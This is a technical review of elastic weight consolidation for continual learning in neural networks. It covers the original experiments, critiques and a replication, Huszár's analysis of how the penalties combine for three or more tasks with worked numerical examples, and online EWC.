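The version that Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017 adds a simpler experiment to those in the 2016 preprint. A linear network with 1,000 weights learns to associate random binary patterns with binary outcomes, one pattern after another. A pattern counts as retained if its signal-to-noise ratio is above 1. At first, the ratio for the oldest pattern falls as $\sqrt{1000/t}$ after $t$ patterns, with or without EWC. As $t$ approaches 1,000, the network's capacity, the ratio starts to fall exponentially under plain gradient descent but stays on the square-root curve under EWC. EWC therefore retains more patterns than plain gradient descent near capacity, but it does worse past capacity.

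This failure is consistent with Bayes' rule, which gives every observation the same weight however old it is. EWC behaves similarly here because the total Fisher values grow in proportion to the number of patterns, so each new pattern changes the weights less than the one before. After 4,000 patterns, the square-root curve is at 0.5, so if all the patterns have equal weight, they are all near that value and none counts as retained. Plain gradient descent has completely lost the old patterns by then but still retains some recent ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not see this problem in their more realistic experiments, probably because those networks were well below capacity.

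### Permuted MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. In permuted MNIST, each task has its own random rearrangement of the 784 pixels, applied to every picture in that task. The labels do not change. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so all the tasks are equally hard for it, but each needs a different solution.

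Kirkpatrick and colleagues first trained a network on three permutations in succession, for 20 epochs (passes through the data) each. The network had two hidden layers of 400 ReLU units and about 478,000 weights. With plain gradient descent, it learned each new task and forgot the earlier ones. A uniform L2 penalty, which ties all weights equally to their old values, preserved task A much better but prevented the network from learning task B properly. With EWC, the network learned B and still performed well on A. The uniform penalty has the same quadratic form as EWC's but doesn't use the Fisher values, so those values must contain useful information about which weights matter.

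Importance scores with no basis in a posterior also work on permuted MNIST. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) compared several penalties after tuning the strength of each. When the network did not know which permutation it was seeing, EWC averaged 91.0% accuracy over all tasks. Synaptic Intelligence, which scores a weight by how much its changes reduced the loss during training, reached 93.9%. Memory Aware Synapses, which scores a weight by how strongly the network's outputs respond to it, reached 94.1%. Good results on this benchmark therefore support protecting important weights, but they don't show that the Laplace approximation is the right way to find them.

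Kirkpatrick and colleagues also compared EWC with dropout on a longer sequence of tasks. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, in this case 20% of the inputs and 50% of the hidden units at each step. Earlier researchers had used it to reduce forgetting, with reasonable results on at most two permutations. For a fair comparison, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each reported number, with layer widths from 400 to 2,000 and learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$, and kept the best. Errors still accumulated with dropout as tasks were added, but grew only modestly with EWC. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) lists the original EWC result as 97% after ten tasks, for a network with two layers of 2,000 units.

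This longer comparison used a stopping rule that does not fit the derivation of EWC. Training on a task ended early if the validation error over all permutations seen so far rose for more than five steps in a row. The weights then returned to the values with the lowest average validation error on the previous datasets. Stopping early can prevent training from reaching the mode that the derivation assumes. The rule also needs held-out examples from every old task, although the old data are assumed to be unavailable.

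### Overlap between the Fisher matrices

EWC could fit several tasks into one network by giving each task its own weights or by letting tasks share them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured the sharing by comparing the Fisher matrices of two tasks. They scaled each matrix so that its diagonal summed to 1, and defined the overlap as one minus the squared Fréchet distance between the scaled matrices. For diagonal matrices, this simplifies to

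$$\text{overlap}=\sum_i\sqrt{\hat F_{1,i}\,\hat F_{2,i}}\,,$$

where $\hat F_{1,i}$ and $\hat F_{2,i}$ are the scaled Fisher values of weight $i$ for the two tasks. The overlap is 1 if the Fisher values of the two tasks are proportional and 0 if no weight matters to both. The two-parameter example from the previous section, with curvatures of $(10, 0.1)$ for task A and $(1, 1)$ for task B, has an overlap of 0.77.

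For this measurement they used a deeper network, with six hidden layers of 100 units. When two tasks differed only in the arrangement of a central 8-by-8-pixel square, the overlap was high in every layer. When they differed in a 26-by-26-pixel square, or 86% of the picture, the overlap was low near the input and higher near the output. This makes sense, since the two tasks have very different inputs but the same ten labels.

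A low overlap makes it easier for EWC to learn the new task without forgetting the old one, because the penalty only weakly constrains most of the weights the new task needs. But the measurement assumes that the Fisher values accurately reflect how much each weight matters. If a weight matters to task A despite having a Fisher value near zero, the overlap understates how much the two tasks share.

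### Why permuted MNIST is a lenient test

Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, call permuted MNIST an unrealistic best case. New situations in the real world tend to look confusingly like old ones, so a network often makes confident mistakes. An image with permuted pixels looks like nothing the network has seen before, and the network's predictions are much less certain.

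Uncertain predictions lead to less forgetting because they produce smaller gradients. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's raw output for class $k$ is $p_k-y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives a probability of 0.99 to a wrong class, the gradient for that class is 0.99. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, the gradient for each wrong class is only 0.1. The gradient for the correct class differs little between the two cases, at about $-1$ in the first and $-0.9$ in the second. With even predictions, though, the gradients for the output biases cancel over a batch with equally many examples of each digit.

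To check this explanation, Farquhar and Gal compared permuted MNIST with a split version, in which the network learns the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. Early in training on the second task, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.453 in the permuted version and 0.003 in the split version. The gradients of the final layer were also much larger in the split version.

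The penalty's gradient depends on how far the weights have moved from the anchor, not on the size of the network's mistakes. It starts at zero and grows with that distance, so large gradients from the new task can do considerable damage before the penalty has much effect. Farquhar and Gal made these measurements with variational continual learning, another approximate Bayesian method with a similar penalty. Making that penalty up to 1,000 times stronger did not significantly help on the split digits, which suggests that it was also pulling the weights in the wrong direction.

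The pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, and a weight attached to an input of zero has a gradient of zero, so the first layer's weights from those pixels have Fisher values close to zero. A new permutation moves informative pixels to many of these positions, so the network can learn it using weights that the penalty hardly restricts. The tasks also do not contradict one another, because no image has one label in task A and another in task B. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) accordingly describes permuted MNIST as an atypical inference task from a Bayesian perspective.

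The high accuracy in the original EWC experiment depended partly on the size and tuning of the network. EWC reached 97% with layers of 2,000 units, but *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* also lists a result of 84% with layers of 100 units. The larger network has about 60 times as many weights. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), EWC's accuracy after a sequence of five permutations ranged from 93.0% on the newest task to 64.5% on the oldest.

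### A replication in 2025

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), at the Swiss university EPFL, repeated the MNIST experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. They used two hidden layers of 400 units and improved the network's performance by adding batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer. The original paper does not make clear whether its network had this. On three permutations, EWC again preserved performance on task A better than plain gradient descent or a uniform penalty, though it sometimes made performance on later tasks slightly worse.

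They also tested rotated MNIST, in which each task turns the digits by a different angle. There was little forgetting with rotations of 0°, 10° and 20°, but with 0°, 40° and 90° there was more than on permuted MNIST. Loke and colleagues suggest that rotation is a more complex transformation. Farquhar and Gal's explanation seems more likely, since a digit turned by 40° still resembles a digit, so the network can confidently misclassify it, while a permuted one looks like noise.

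The ten-task comparison gave weaker support for EWC. On permuted MNIST, with ten epochs per task, EWC was significantly better than plain gradient descent only on the first task, and the two methods had similar accuracy over all ten. When the tasks were ten rotations from 0° to 90°, EWC was noticeably better both on the first task and overall.

The replication also revealed a problem with early stopping. When Loke and colleagues allowed up to 100 epochs per task and stopped training according to the error on all tasks so far, most tasks received only about two epochs of effective training. Training stopped because the network was forgetting old tasks, not because it was overfitting the new one. Such a rule limits forgetting by itself, which makes it harder to tell how much the penalty contributes.

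Cross-validation favoured a penalty strength of $\lambda=1000$, and the final three-task experiments used 10,000 or 20,000. These tuned values are far above the 1 that Bayes' rule gives for tasks of equal size and an averaged loss, although part of the gap could come from the way the code averages squared gradients. Training sometimes diverged at very large values, as Maltoni and Lomonaco's analysis of step sizes predicts.

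The study only partly replicated the original results. Its accuracies were lower, and it reports the final scores only as curves. The validation set used for early stopping included the test sets of earlier tasks, so the early-stopping results do not reliably measure performance on unseen data. Loke and colleagues suspected that the near-perfect original results might have depended on undisclosed training tricks. But they had little computing power for tuning, and differences in settings could also explain the gap.

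### Ten Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues next applied EWC to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each possible action. They chose ten sets of ten games from a pool of 19 that an ordinary DQN could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames, and ran each set with four random seeds. The agent played one game at a time for long periods, in random order, and returned to the same games several times.

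The score for each game was 0 for random play and 1 for human-level play or better, so the maximum total was 10. The penalty, with $\lambda=400$, protected a game only after the agent had played 20 million frames of it. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1, because the agent never learned to play more than one game at once. With EWC, it learned to play several, but its total was lower than that of ten DQNs each trained on one game.

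The agents had several other aids:

- The agent kept a separate buffer of recent experience for each game it recognised, and learned from stored experience as well as new play. The paper's text gives the size of the buffer as 500,000 experiences, while its table of settings gives 50,000.
- Every unit had a bias and a multiplicative gain specific to each game. These come to about 2,500 numbers per game, compared with about 6.6 million shared weights, but they can change the output of every unit.
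- A separate statistical model of the screen inferred which game the agent was playing. Giving the agent the correct answer instead improved the score only modestly.
- The network had about four times as many parameters as a standard DQN.

The comparison between agents with and without the penalty still shows that EWC made a difference, but not how well the penalty would have worked without the other aids. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of EWC on an agent that learned four parking tasks in succession and kept no buffer of old experience. Between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.904 without EWC and 0.764 with the best EWC settings. Another agent learned from a single buffer shared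 by all tasks and kept its first skill as long as enough old experience stayed in the buffer. Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept a separate buffer for each game, so their agent lacked this protection, but it could draw on a game's old experience when that game returned.

Other researchers had difficulty with EWC in reinforcement learning. *Continual Learning* (2020) reports that no value of $\lambda$ worked on its sequence of tasks, because the network either forgot the old tasks or could not learn new ones. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) found that mixing 25% old experience into training worked significantly better than EWC on a later sequence of Atari games. An agent with no protection against forgetting relearned games quickly when they returned, and on some games it did better than EWC over the whole run. Performance on a schedule with returning games therefore depends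 on fast relearning as well as memory.

The Bayesian derivation applies only loosely to these experiments. It assumes a fixed dataset and a loss that is a negative log likelihood. A DQN instead learns to match targets that depend partly on its own estimates of future reward, and its data change as its play improves. So there is no exact posterior given "the data from game A" for the penalty to approximate.

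### The perturbation test

To find out why EWC performed worse than ten separate networks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether the Fisher values correctly identified the important weights. They trained an agent on a single game, added different amounts of random noise to its weights, and measured its score over ten full episodes at each noise level, drawing new noise at every time step. They published the curves for Breakout and reported the same pattern for every game they tried.

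According to the quadratic approximation, changing each weight $i$ by $\delta_i$ increases the loss by about $\frac12\sum_i F_i\delta_i^2$. The test used three kinds of Gaussian noise, for which this formula predicts different increases.

| Noise | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: the same variance for every weight | Most harmful | Most harmful |
| Inverse Fisher: more variance for weights with small Fisher values | Less harmful | Less harmful than uniform noise |
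| Null space: noise only in directions with zero Fisher information | Harmless | As harmful as inverse-Fisher noise |

The inverse-Fisher noise imitates the changes that EWC permits. Its variance for weight $i$ is $1/(F_i+c)$, where the constant $c$ keeps the variance finite when $F_i=0$. This noise did less damage than uniform noise, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that the diagonal of the Fisher matrix is a good estimate of the weights' importance. This result supports the Bayesian account better than the permuted MNIST results do, because it checks the Fisher values without a second task.

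The null-space result contradicts the account because disturbing weights with a Fisher value of 0 unexpectedly did some harm. Null-space noise and inverse-Fisher noise predictably had similar effects, since they disturb mostly the same weights. For example, if half the weights have a Fisher value of 9.9, the other half have a value of 0, and $c=0.1$, then the variances are 0.1 and 10. The weights with a value of 0 therefore receive 99% of the inverse-Fisher noise.

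Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that they were overconfident that certain weights were unimportant, and that the method's main limitation was probably that it "under-estimates parameter uncertainty". This wording is confusing, because a Fisher value of zero corresponds to a Gaussian with infinite variance, which overstates the uncertainty about the weight itself. The method leaves out uncertainty about the variance, since it estimates each weight's precision at a single point and then treats the estimate as exact, even when it is zero. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call this use of a point estimate a significant weakness and suggest that Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over each weight during training, might improve on it.

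The quadratic approximation is a more likely cause of the misleading zeros than the diagonal approximation. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit is $-1$ on every example. The unit outputs zero and small changes to its bias have no effect, so the bias has a Fisher value of zero. But increasing the bias by 2 makes the unit output 1, which can change the network's behaviour. A limited sample could also produce misleading zeros. In the Atari experiments, each set of Fisher values came from 100 batches of 32 experiences, and an agent with noisy weights can reach positions missing from this sample. The diagonal approximation is probably not a cause, because if a diagonal entry of a Fisher matrix is exactly zero, all the other entries in its row and column must be zero too, and dropping them loses nothing.

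These errors matter for EWC because a weight with a Fisher value of zero has no spring, and increasing $\lambda$ cannot give it one.

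## 2017–2018: combining penalties for three or more tasks

The derivation from Bayes' rule covers two tasks, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks on as many as ten. They extended the penalty to a third task in a couple of sentences. When the network moves on to task C, EWC keeps the weights close to the values learned for both A and B. It can do this with two separate penalties or with one, because the sum of two quadratics is itself a quadratic. Each penalty has its anchor at the weights the network had when it finished the task in question. For task C, the objective is then

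$$\mathcal{L}_C(\theta)+\frac12\sum_i\lambda_AF_{A,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2+\frac12\sum_i\lambda_BF_{B,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{B,i})^2 ,$$

where $\theta^*_B$ is the result of training on B with A's penalty in place, and each old task may have its own penalty strength.

Huszár objected in December 2017 that these penalties count task A's data twice. Training on B included A's penalty, so $\theta^*_B$ is already a compromise between the two tasks. Holding the weights near $\theta^*_B$ therefore protects A as well as B, and the penalty around $\theta^*_A$ protects A again.

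### What Bayes' rule gives for a third task

The posterior after A and B becomes the prior for C:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B,D_C)=\mathcal{L}_C(\theta)-\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)+\text{constant}.$$

We need a quadratic approximation to the second term on the right. We cannot compute this term exactly, because A's data are gone, but we already have an approximation to it, namely the objective that we minimised while training on B:

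$$J_B(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)+\frac12\sum_i\left(\lambda_AF_{A,i}+\frac1{\sigma^2}\right)(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2 .$$

Huszár keeps the Gaussian prior, with variance $\sigma^2$, in his derivation. Setting $1/\sigma^2$ to zero recovers EWC, which ignores the prior. He then applies the Laplace approximation a second time, to $J_B$ itself:

1. Expand $J_B$ around its own minimum, $\theta^*_B$. The slope of $J_B$ is zero there, so the expansion has no linear term.
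2. Find the curvature that the old penalty contributes. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so this is still $\lambda_AF_{A,i}+1/\sigma^2$, even though the expansion is now around $\theta^*_B$ instead of $\theta^*_A$.
3. Find the curvature that B's loss contributes. As for task A, this is approximately the number of examples times the diagonal Fisher information, and $\lambda_B$ replaces the number of examples.

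Adding the two curvatures gives the objective for task C:

$$\mathcal{L}_C(\theta)+\frac12\sum_i\left(\lambda_AF_{A,i}+\lambda_BF_{B,i}+\frac1{\sigma^2}\right)(\theta_i-\theta^*_{B,i})^2 .$$

The same steps work for every later task. For task $T$, with $S$ the task immediately before it,

$$\theta^*_T=\arg\min_\theta\left\{\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)+\frac12\sum_i\left(\sum_{t<T}\lambda_tF_{t,i}+\frac1{\sigma^2}\right)(\theta_i-\theta^*_{S,i})^2\right\}.$$

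A single penalty keeps the weights close to their values after the most recently completed task, and its strength is the sum of the Fisher terms from all the earlier tasks. The weights saved after older tasks no longer appear in the penalty.

This single penalty and Kirkpatrick and colleagues' separate penalties are equally stiff. Without the prior, completing the square turns the two separate penalties into one with stiffness $\lambda_AF_{A,i}+\lambda_BF_{B,i}$ and its anchor at

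$$m_i=\frac{\lambda_AF_{A,i}\,\theta^*_{A,i}+\lambda_BF_{B,i}\,\theta^*_{B,i}}{\lambda_AF_{A,i}+\lambda_BF_{B,i}} .$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues were right that the two penalties can be merged into one, but the merged penalty is anchored at a weighted average of $\theta^*_A$ and $\theta^*_B$, when it should be anchored at $\theta^*_B$. Double-counting moves the anchor back towards $\theta^*_A$ but does not change the stiffness, so the weights still get stiffer as tasks accumulate under Huszár's penalty. Later versions of EWC address this by discounting old tasks.

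The mistake comes from a missing linear term. At $\theta^*_B$, the gradient of B's loss balances the gradient of A's penalty, so B's loss still has a slope there. B's separate penalty leaves out this slope, as if B's loss had its minimum at $\theta^*_B$. The two-task derivation had no linear term for A because it assumed that training on A reached a mode of the posterior given A's data. Training on B reaches a mode of the posterior given both tasks' data, not the optimum for B alone.

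Huszár notes that his version needs only the latest weights and a running sum of the Fisher terms, so its storage does not grow with the number of tasks. This takes less storage than saving a separate anchor and set of Fisher values for every task, as some programs do. The original penalties can also be kept in a fixed amount of storage, because running sums of $\lambda_tF_{t,i}$ and $\lambda_tF_{t,i}\theta^*_{t,i}$ determine their total up to an additive constant.

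### A four-task example

A model with a single weight learns four tasks in sequence, with losses $\frac12\theta^2$, $\frac12(\theta-6)^2$, $\frac12(\theta-12)^2$ and $\frac12(\theta-18)^2$. The optima are A = 0, B = 6, C = 12 and D = 18. Every loss has a curvature of 1, and we set every $\lambda$ to 1 and ignore the prior. Because the losses are quadratic, the Laplace approximation is exact, so a correct method should end each task at the joint optimum of the tasks so far, which is the average of their optima.

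After A, the weight is 0. Training on B with A's penalty ends at $(0+6)/2=3$ under both versions, since they differ only from the third task onwards. For task C, the single penalty has a stiffness of 2 and its anchor at 3. The separate penalties have a stiffness of 1 each and anchors at 0 and 3. The results are

$$\frac{2\times3+12}{3}=6\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0+3+12}{3}=5 .$$

For task D, the single penalty has a stiffness of 3 and its anchor at 6, while the separate penalties have anchors at 0, 3 and 5:

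$$\frac{3\times6+18}{4}=9\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0+3+5+18}{4}=6.5 .$$

| After training on | Joint optimum | Single penalty | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 6.5 |

With the separate penalties, the four losses total 102.5 at the end, compared with 90 at the joint optimum. Task D is affected most, with a loss of 66.1 instead of 40.5, because the penalties keep the weight too close to its earlier values.

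To see how much each task counts, write the optima as $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ and follow them through the calculation. After B, the weight is $(a+b)/2$. After C, the separate penalties give

$$\theta^*_C=\frac13\left(a+\frac{a+b}2+c\right)=\frac{1.5\,a+0.5\,b+c}{3},$$

and after D

$$\theta^*_D=\frac14\left(a+\frac{a+b}2+\frac{1.5\,a+0.5\,b+c}3+d\right)=\frac{2a+\frac23b+\frac13c+d}{4}.$$

In a joint optimum, all the coefficients in the numerator would be 1.

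| Tasks learned | A counts | B counts | C counts | D counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

Huszár describes the result as a systematic bias in favour of tasks learned earlier. In this example, only the first task gains, and the tasks in the middle lose. B's penalty has the right stiffness but is centred at 3, halfway between the optima of A and B, so it favours A as much as B.

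The pattern continues in longer sequences. With equal curvatures, the $t$-th task counts $T/(t(t+1))$ times after $T$ tasks, except for the newest, which counts once. After ten tasks, the first counts 5 times, the second 1.67 times, the third 0.83 times and the ninth only 0.11 times. The first task therefore determines half of the final average, however many tasks follow. A new task counts fully while the network is learning it but loses most of its influence as soon as the next one arrives, as when the ninth task falls from 1 to 0.11 on the arrival of the tenth.

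The separate penalties also make the result depend on the order of the tasks. If the optima are 0, 6 and 12, training with the single penalty ends at 6 in any order. With separate penalties, it ends at 4 if the order is 0, 12, 6 and at 8 if it is 12, 0, 6.

### Which weights the double-counting affects

A network has many weights, and tasks usually differ in how much they depend on each one. Suppose that A and B have quadratic losses with curvatures $F_A$ and $F_B$ along some weight, that their optima are a distance $d$ apart, and that every $\lambda$ is 1. Training on B moves the weight a fraction $F_B/(F_A+F_B)$ of the distance from A's optimum to B's, and the correct anchor for task C is there. The separate penalties put the combined anchor too close to A's optimum by

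$$\frac{F_AF_B}{(F_A+F_B)^2}\,d .$$

If the weight doesn't matter at all to one of the tasks, the error is zero. If it is 100 times as important to one task as to the other, the error is about 1% of $d$. The error is largest, a quarter of $d$, when the weight is equally important to both. In the example, this is the gap between 1.5 and 3. Double-counting thus affects weights that matter to both tasks but have a different best value for each. The errors add up over later tasks. By task D in the example, the combined anchor is at 2.67 instead of 6.

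Permuted MNIST is therefore a poor benchmark for telling the two versions apart. The overlap measurements showed that tasks with very different permutations share few important weights near the input, where most of the network's weights are. When only one of the two tasks uses a weight, both versions anchor it at the same value.

### Separate penalties with corrected anchors

Separate penalties are still useful because they let the network return to an old dataset. The single penalty merges all the earlier tasks, so none can be removed later. Suppose that A's data become available again after task C in the example. The single penalty has a stiffness of 3 and its anchor at 6, and adding A's real loss to it gives $(3\times6+0)/4=4.5$. Counting A's data twice moves the result away from the joint optimum.

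Huszár therefore also derived a version with one penalty per task and corrected anchors, which restore the missing linear term. In the example, B's loss has a slope of $-3$ at $\theta^*_B=3$. A parabola with that slope there and a curvature of 1 has its minimum 3 units further on, at 6, which is B's own optimum.

In general, the separate penalties have to add up to the single one. For each weight, this requires the anchor of task $T$ to be

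$$\tilde\theta_T=\frac{\left(\sum_{t\le T}\lambda_tF_t+\frac1{\sigma^2}\right)\theta^*_T-\sum_{t<T}\lambda_tF_t\,\tilde\theta_t}{\lambda_TF_T}.$$

For the example, this gives corrected anchors of $(2\times3-0)/1=6$ for B, $(3\times6-0-6)/1=12$ for C and $(4\times9-0-6-12)/1=18$ for D, each of which is the optimum of its task.

Equation 13 of Huszár's 2017 note divides by $F_T$ alone. Comparing the terms linear in $\theta$ on both sides of the preceding equation shows that the denominator should be $\lambda_TF_T$. (That equation also lacks a factor of one half in front of the prior's term.) The error has no effect if $\lambda_T=1$. But if each task in the example has ten data points with a Fisher value of 0.1 each, and $\lambda=10$, the products $\lambda F$ are still 1 and the correct anchor for B is still 6, while the printed formula gives 60.

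With corrected anchors, we can return to A's data by removing A's penalty, keeping those of B and C, and training on A's data as if for the first time. In the example, this gives $(6+12+0)/3=6$, the joint optimum. With the original anchors, the same procedure gives $(3+5+0)/3=2.67$.

When the losses are exactly quadratic, revisiting task A has no benefit. Otherwise, it lets us make a new quadratic approximation of A's loss near the current weights, as in the Laplace propagation of Eskin, Smola and Vishwanathan. Huszár adds that this applies only to the same data. New examples of an old task are new evidence, so the old penalty should stay when the network trains on them.

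The corrected penalties also provide a running estimate of the network's loss on tasks whose data are gone. At 9, the joint optimum after task D, B's true loss is 4.5. B's corrected penalty, $\frac12(9-6)^2$, is also 4.5, while the penalty anchored at 3 is 18.

These uses depend on accurate Fisher values, because the correction extrapolates from the weights that training reached. If B's curvature in the example were estimated as 0.5 instead of 1, the corrected anchor would be at 9 instead of 6. The single penalty avoids this extrapolation because its anchor is a set of weights that training reached.

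### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS, which published the final version of the EWC paper, printed the objection as a letter in February 2018. In *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation*, Huszár (2018) calls the method "remarkably effective" despite its simplicity and criticizes only the step from two tasks to many. In his demonstration with three linear regression tasks, the original penalties are sensitive to the order of the tasks.

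Linear regression is a useful test because its loss is exactly quadratic if the noise is Gaussian with a known variance. The Hessian depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for every setting of the weights, and the Laplace approximation introduces no error. Any difference between sequential and joint training must then come from how the penalties are combined, or from dropping the Hessian's off-diagonal entries if the inputs are correlated. The four-task example is a linear regression with one data point per task, each with an input of 1, and outputs of 0, 6, 12 and 18.

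The demonstration shows that the original penalties do not follow from Bayes' rule, which the algebra had already established. It does not show whether the error is noticeable in a deep network, where every other step of the derivation is also approximate. Huszár concedes in the letter that the original penalties may cause no loss of performance in practice.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Huszár*, accept that the two forms of the penalty differ when there are more than two tasks. They defend the EWC penalty on empirical grounds, calling it "empirically valid" in the letter's subtitle. They argue that Huszár's analysis rests on three assumptions that do not hold for the tasks they studied, including that training switches to the next task only at convergence. They suggest that separate penalties might even work better, citing the range of penalties they tried in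 their own work, and call for empirical studies to compare the alternatives.

The reply's point about convergence is fair. The stopping rule used on permuted MNIST could end training before it reached a minimum, and there is no reason to expect an Atari agent that switches games on a schedule to be at a minimum when it switches. But the two-task derivation also assumes convergence, so the objection applies to the original penalty even before a third task is added. The reply therefore defends EWC's practical performance but gives up some of its theoretical justification. It also gives no reason to expect the errors from unfinished training to cancel those from double-counting.

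The disagreement is partly about what counts as a defect. Huszár asked whether the penalty approximates the posterior, and the original penalty does not for three or more tasks, even under ideal conditions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wanted to reduce forgetting, and their experiments show that the penalty does so. The published experiments did not test a single penalty, so they don't show whether one would have done better or worse.

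### When the inconsistent penalties do better

Consistency with Bayes' rule does not guarantee a more accurate result when the quadratic approximation is poor. For example, suppose the throws in the earlier coin model come in three batches of 100, with 99 heads in A, 50 in B and 50 in C. The exact probability of heads after all three is $199/300$, or about 0.663.

After A, the mode of the log-odds is 4.60 and the curvature is $100\times0.99\times0.01=0.99$. That curvature is correct at the mode, but A's loss becomes much steeper as the log-odds fall towards zero, the value for a fair coin. Moving from the mode to zero raises A's true loss by 63.7 but raises the quadratic approximation by only 10.5, so A's penalty is much too weak in that region. Training on B ends at a probability of 0.544 under both versions, whereas the exact answer for A and B together is 0.745.

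The two versions start to differ at batch C. The single penalty ends at 0.522, while the separate penalties stay at 0.544, which is closer to 0.663 but still far from it. Counting A's data twice restores some of the strength that the quadratic approximation lost. If the approximation had exaggerated A's loss instead, double-counting would have made the result worse.

In this example, the order of the batches matters far more than the choice of penalty. If the two batches with 50 heads come first and the one with 99 comes last, both versions end at about 0.66, very close to the exact answer. The anchors after the first and second batches are the same, so nothing is double-counted. The quadratic approximation of a fair coin's loss is also accurate over the distance the third batch moves the estimate.

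Neural networks may well behave as in the unfavourable order, since confident and correct predictions on A leave them with small Fisher values too. Extra protection for the oldest task could then help, but the original penalties do not adjust its amount to the size of the error.

### How tuning can hide the bias

Huszár points out that giving later tasks a larger $\lambda$ partly offsets the bias from double-counting, so an automatic search over $\lambda$ might keep the bias from ever showing up in experiments. Even a single $\lambda$ shared by all tasks can hide it. In the example with optima at 0, 6 and 12, separate penalties with $\lambda=0.71$ give a weight of about 6, the correct value, after task C. A search that checked only this final result would choose that $\lambda$, and the bias would go unnoticed even though the weight after task B was 3.5 instead of 3.

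This repair works only for that set of optima. A general repair has to reproduce the single penalty, which we can do for task C by setting $\lambda_A$ to 0 and multiplying B's Fisher value by $1+F_A/F_B$. The multiplier is 2 for a weight equally important to both tasks and 5 for a weight four times as important to A. Since $\lambda_B$ is one number for the whole network, it cannot be right for both weights. Tuning can reduce the average error or move it to weights where it does less damage, but it cannot remove the bias when $F_A/F_B$ varies between weights.

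A fair comparison of the two versions would need at least three tasks that compete for the same weights, a separate search for the best $\lambda$ under each version, and accuracy figures for each task as well as the average. Based on the four-task example, separate penalties should favour the first task at the expense of the middle ones, and these effects can cancel in an average.

Researchers continued to use both versions after the exchange. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that the original paper derived the penalty for only two tasks, and lists the theoretical basis of EWC among the unresolved questions. *Three types of incremental learning* (2022) uses a separate penalty for each earlier task, anchored at the weights reached directly after that task, with a single $\lambda$ for all of them, chosen by grid search. Van de Ven instead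 used the single-penalty version described by Huszár in his 2025 experiments on the Fisher information. He also remarks that the original paper came without official code. Published scores for "EWC" on three or more tasks can therefore come from two different objectives. Comparing scores across papers does not show which objective is better, because the papers also differ in their networks, their tuning and how they compute the Fisher values.

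## From 2018: online versions with one running penalty

Three months after the exchange in PNAS, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), a DeepMind group that included Pascanu, adopted Huszár's single penalty and added a discount for older tasks. *Progress & Compress*, their paper, called this version online EWC. It has one anchor, the weights at the end of the most recent task, and one running sum of Fisher values, which is multiplied by a number $\gamma$, at most 1, each time a new task begins.

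For task $T$, with $S$ the task immediately before it, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\gamma\,\bar F_{S,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{S,i})^2 .$$

After training on $T$, we calculate its Fisher values $F_T$ at the new weights, move the anchor to $\theta^*_T$ and update the running sum:

$$\bar F_{T,i}=\gamma\,\bar F_{S,i}+F_{T,i}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, this is Huszár's penalty without the prior. With $\gamma=0$, the penalty disappears and we are back to ordinary training.

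As with Huszár's version, the storage online EWC needs does not grow with the number of tasks. For a network with 10 million weights, it needs 80 MB, while storing a separate anchor and set of Fisher values for each of 50 tasks would take 4 GB.

They also normalise each task's Fisher values before adding them to the sum, so that every task gets equal protection. Suppose two weights have Fisher values of $(8, 2)$ for task A and $(0.1, 0.3)$ for task B. The plain sum is $(8.1, 2.3)$, which B hardly affects. If we first scale each task's values to add up to 1, the sum is $(1.05, 0.95)$.

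They normalise the Fisher values because more deterministic policies (rules for choosing actions) have larger ones. The coin model has the opposite pattern, since $q(1-q)$ shrinks as the outcome becomes predictable. In both cases, the overall size of the Fisher values depends on the network's confidence, and normalising removes that effect. But it also removes real evidence, because under Bayes' rule a task that constrains the weights tightly should count for more than one that barely constrains them.

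### Fifty alphabets and six games

The main test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each alphabet as a task. A small convolutional network learned all 50 in sequence and then repeated the sequence four times. The accuracies below are averages over all alphabets.

| Method | After one pass | After five passes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217,000 |
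| EWC, separate penalties | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446,000 |
| Progress & Compress | 70.3% | 82.8% | 659,000 |
| One network per alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.68 million |

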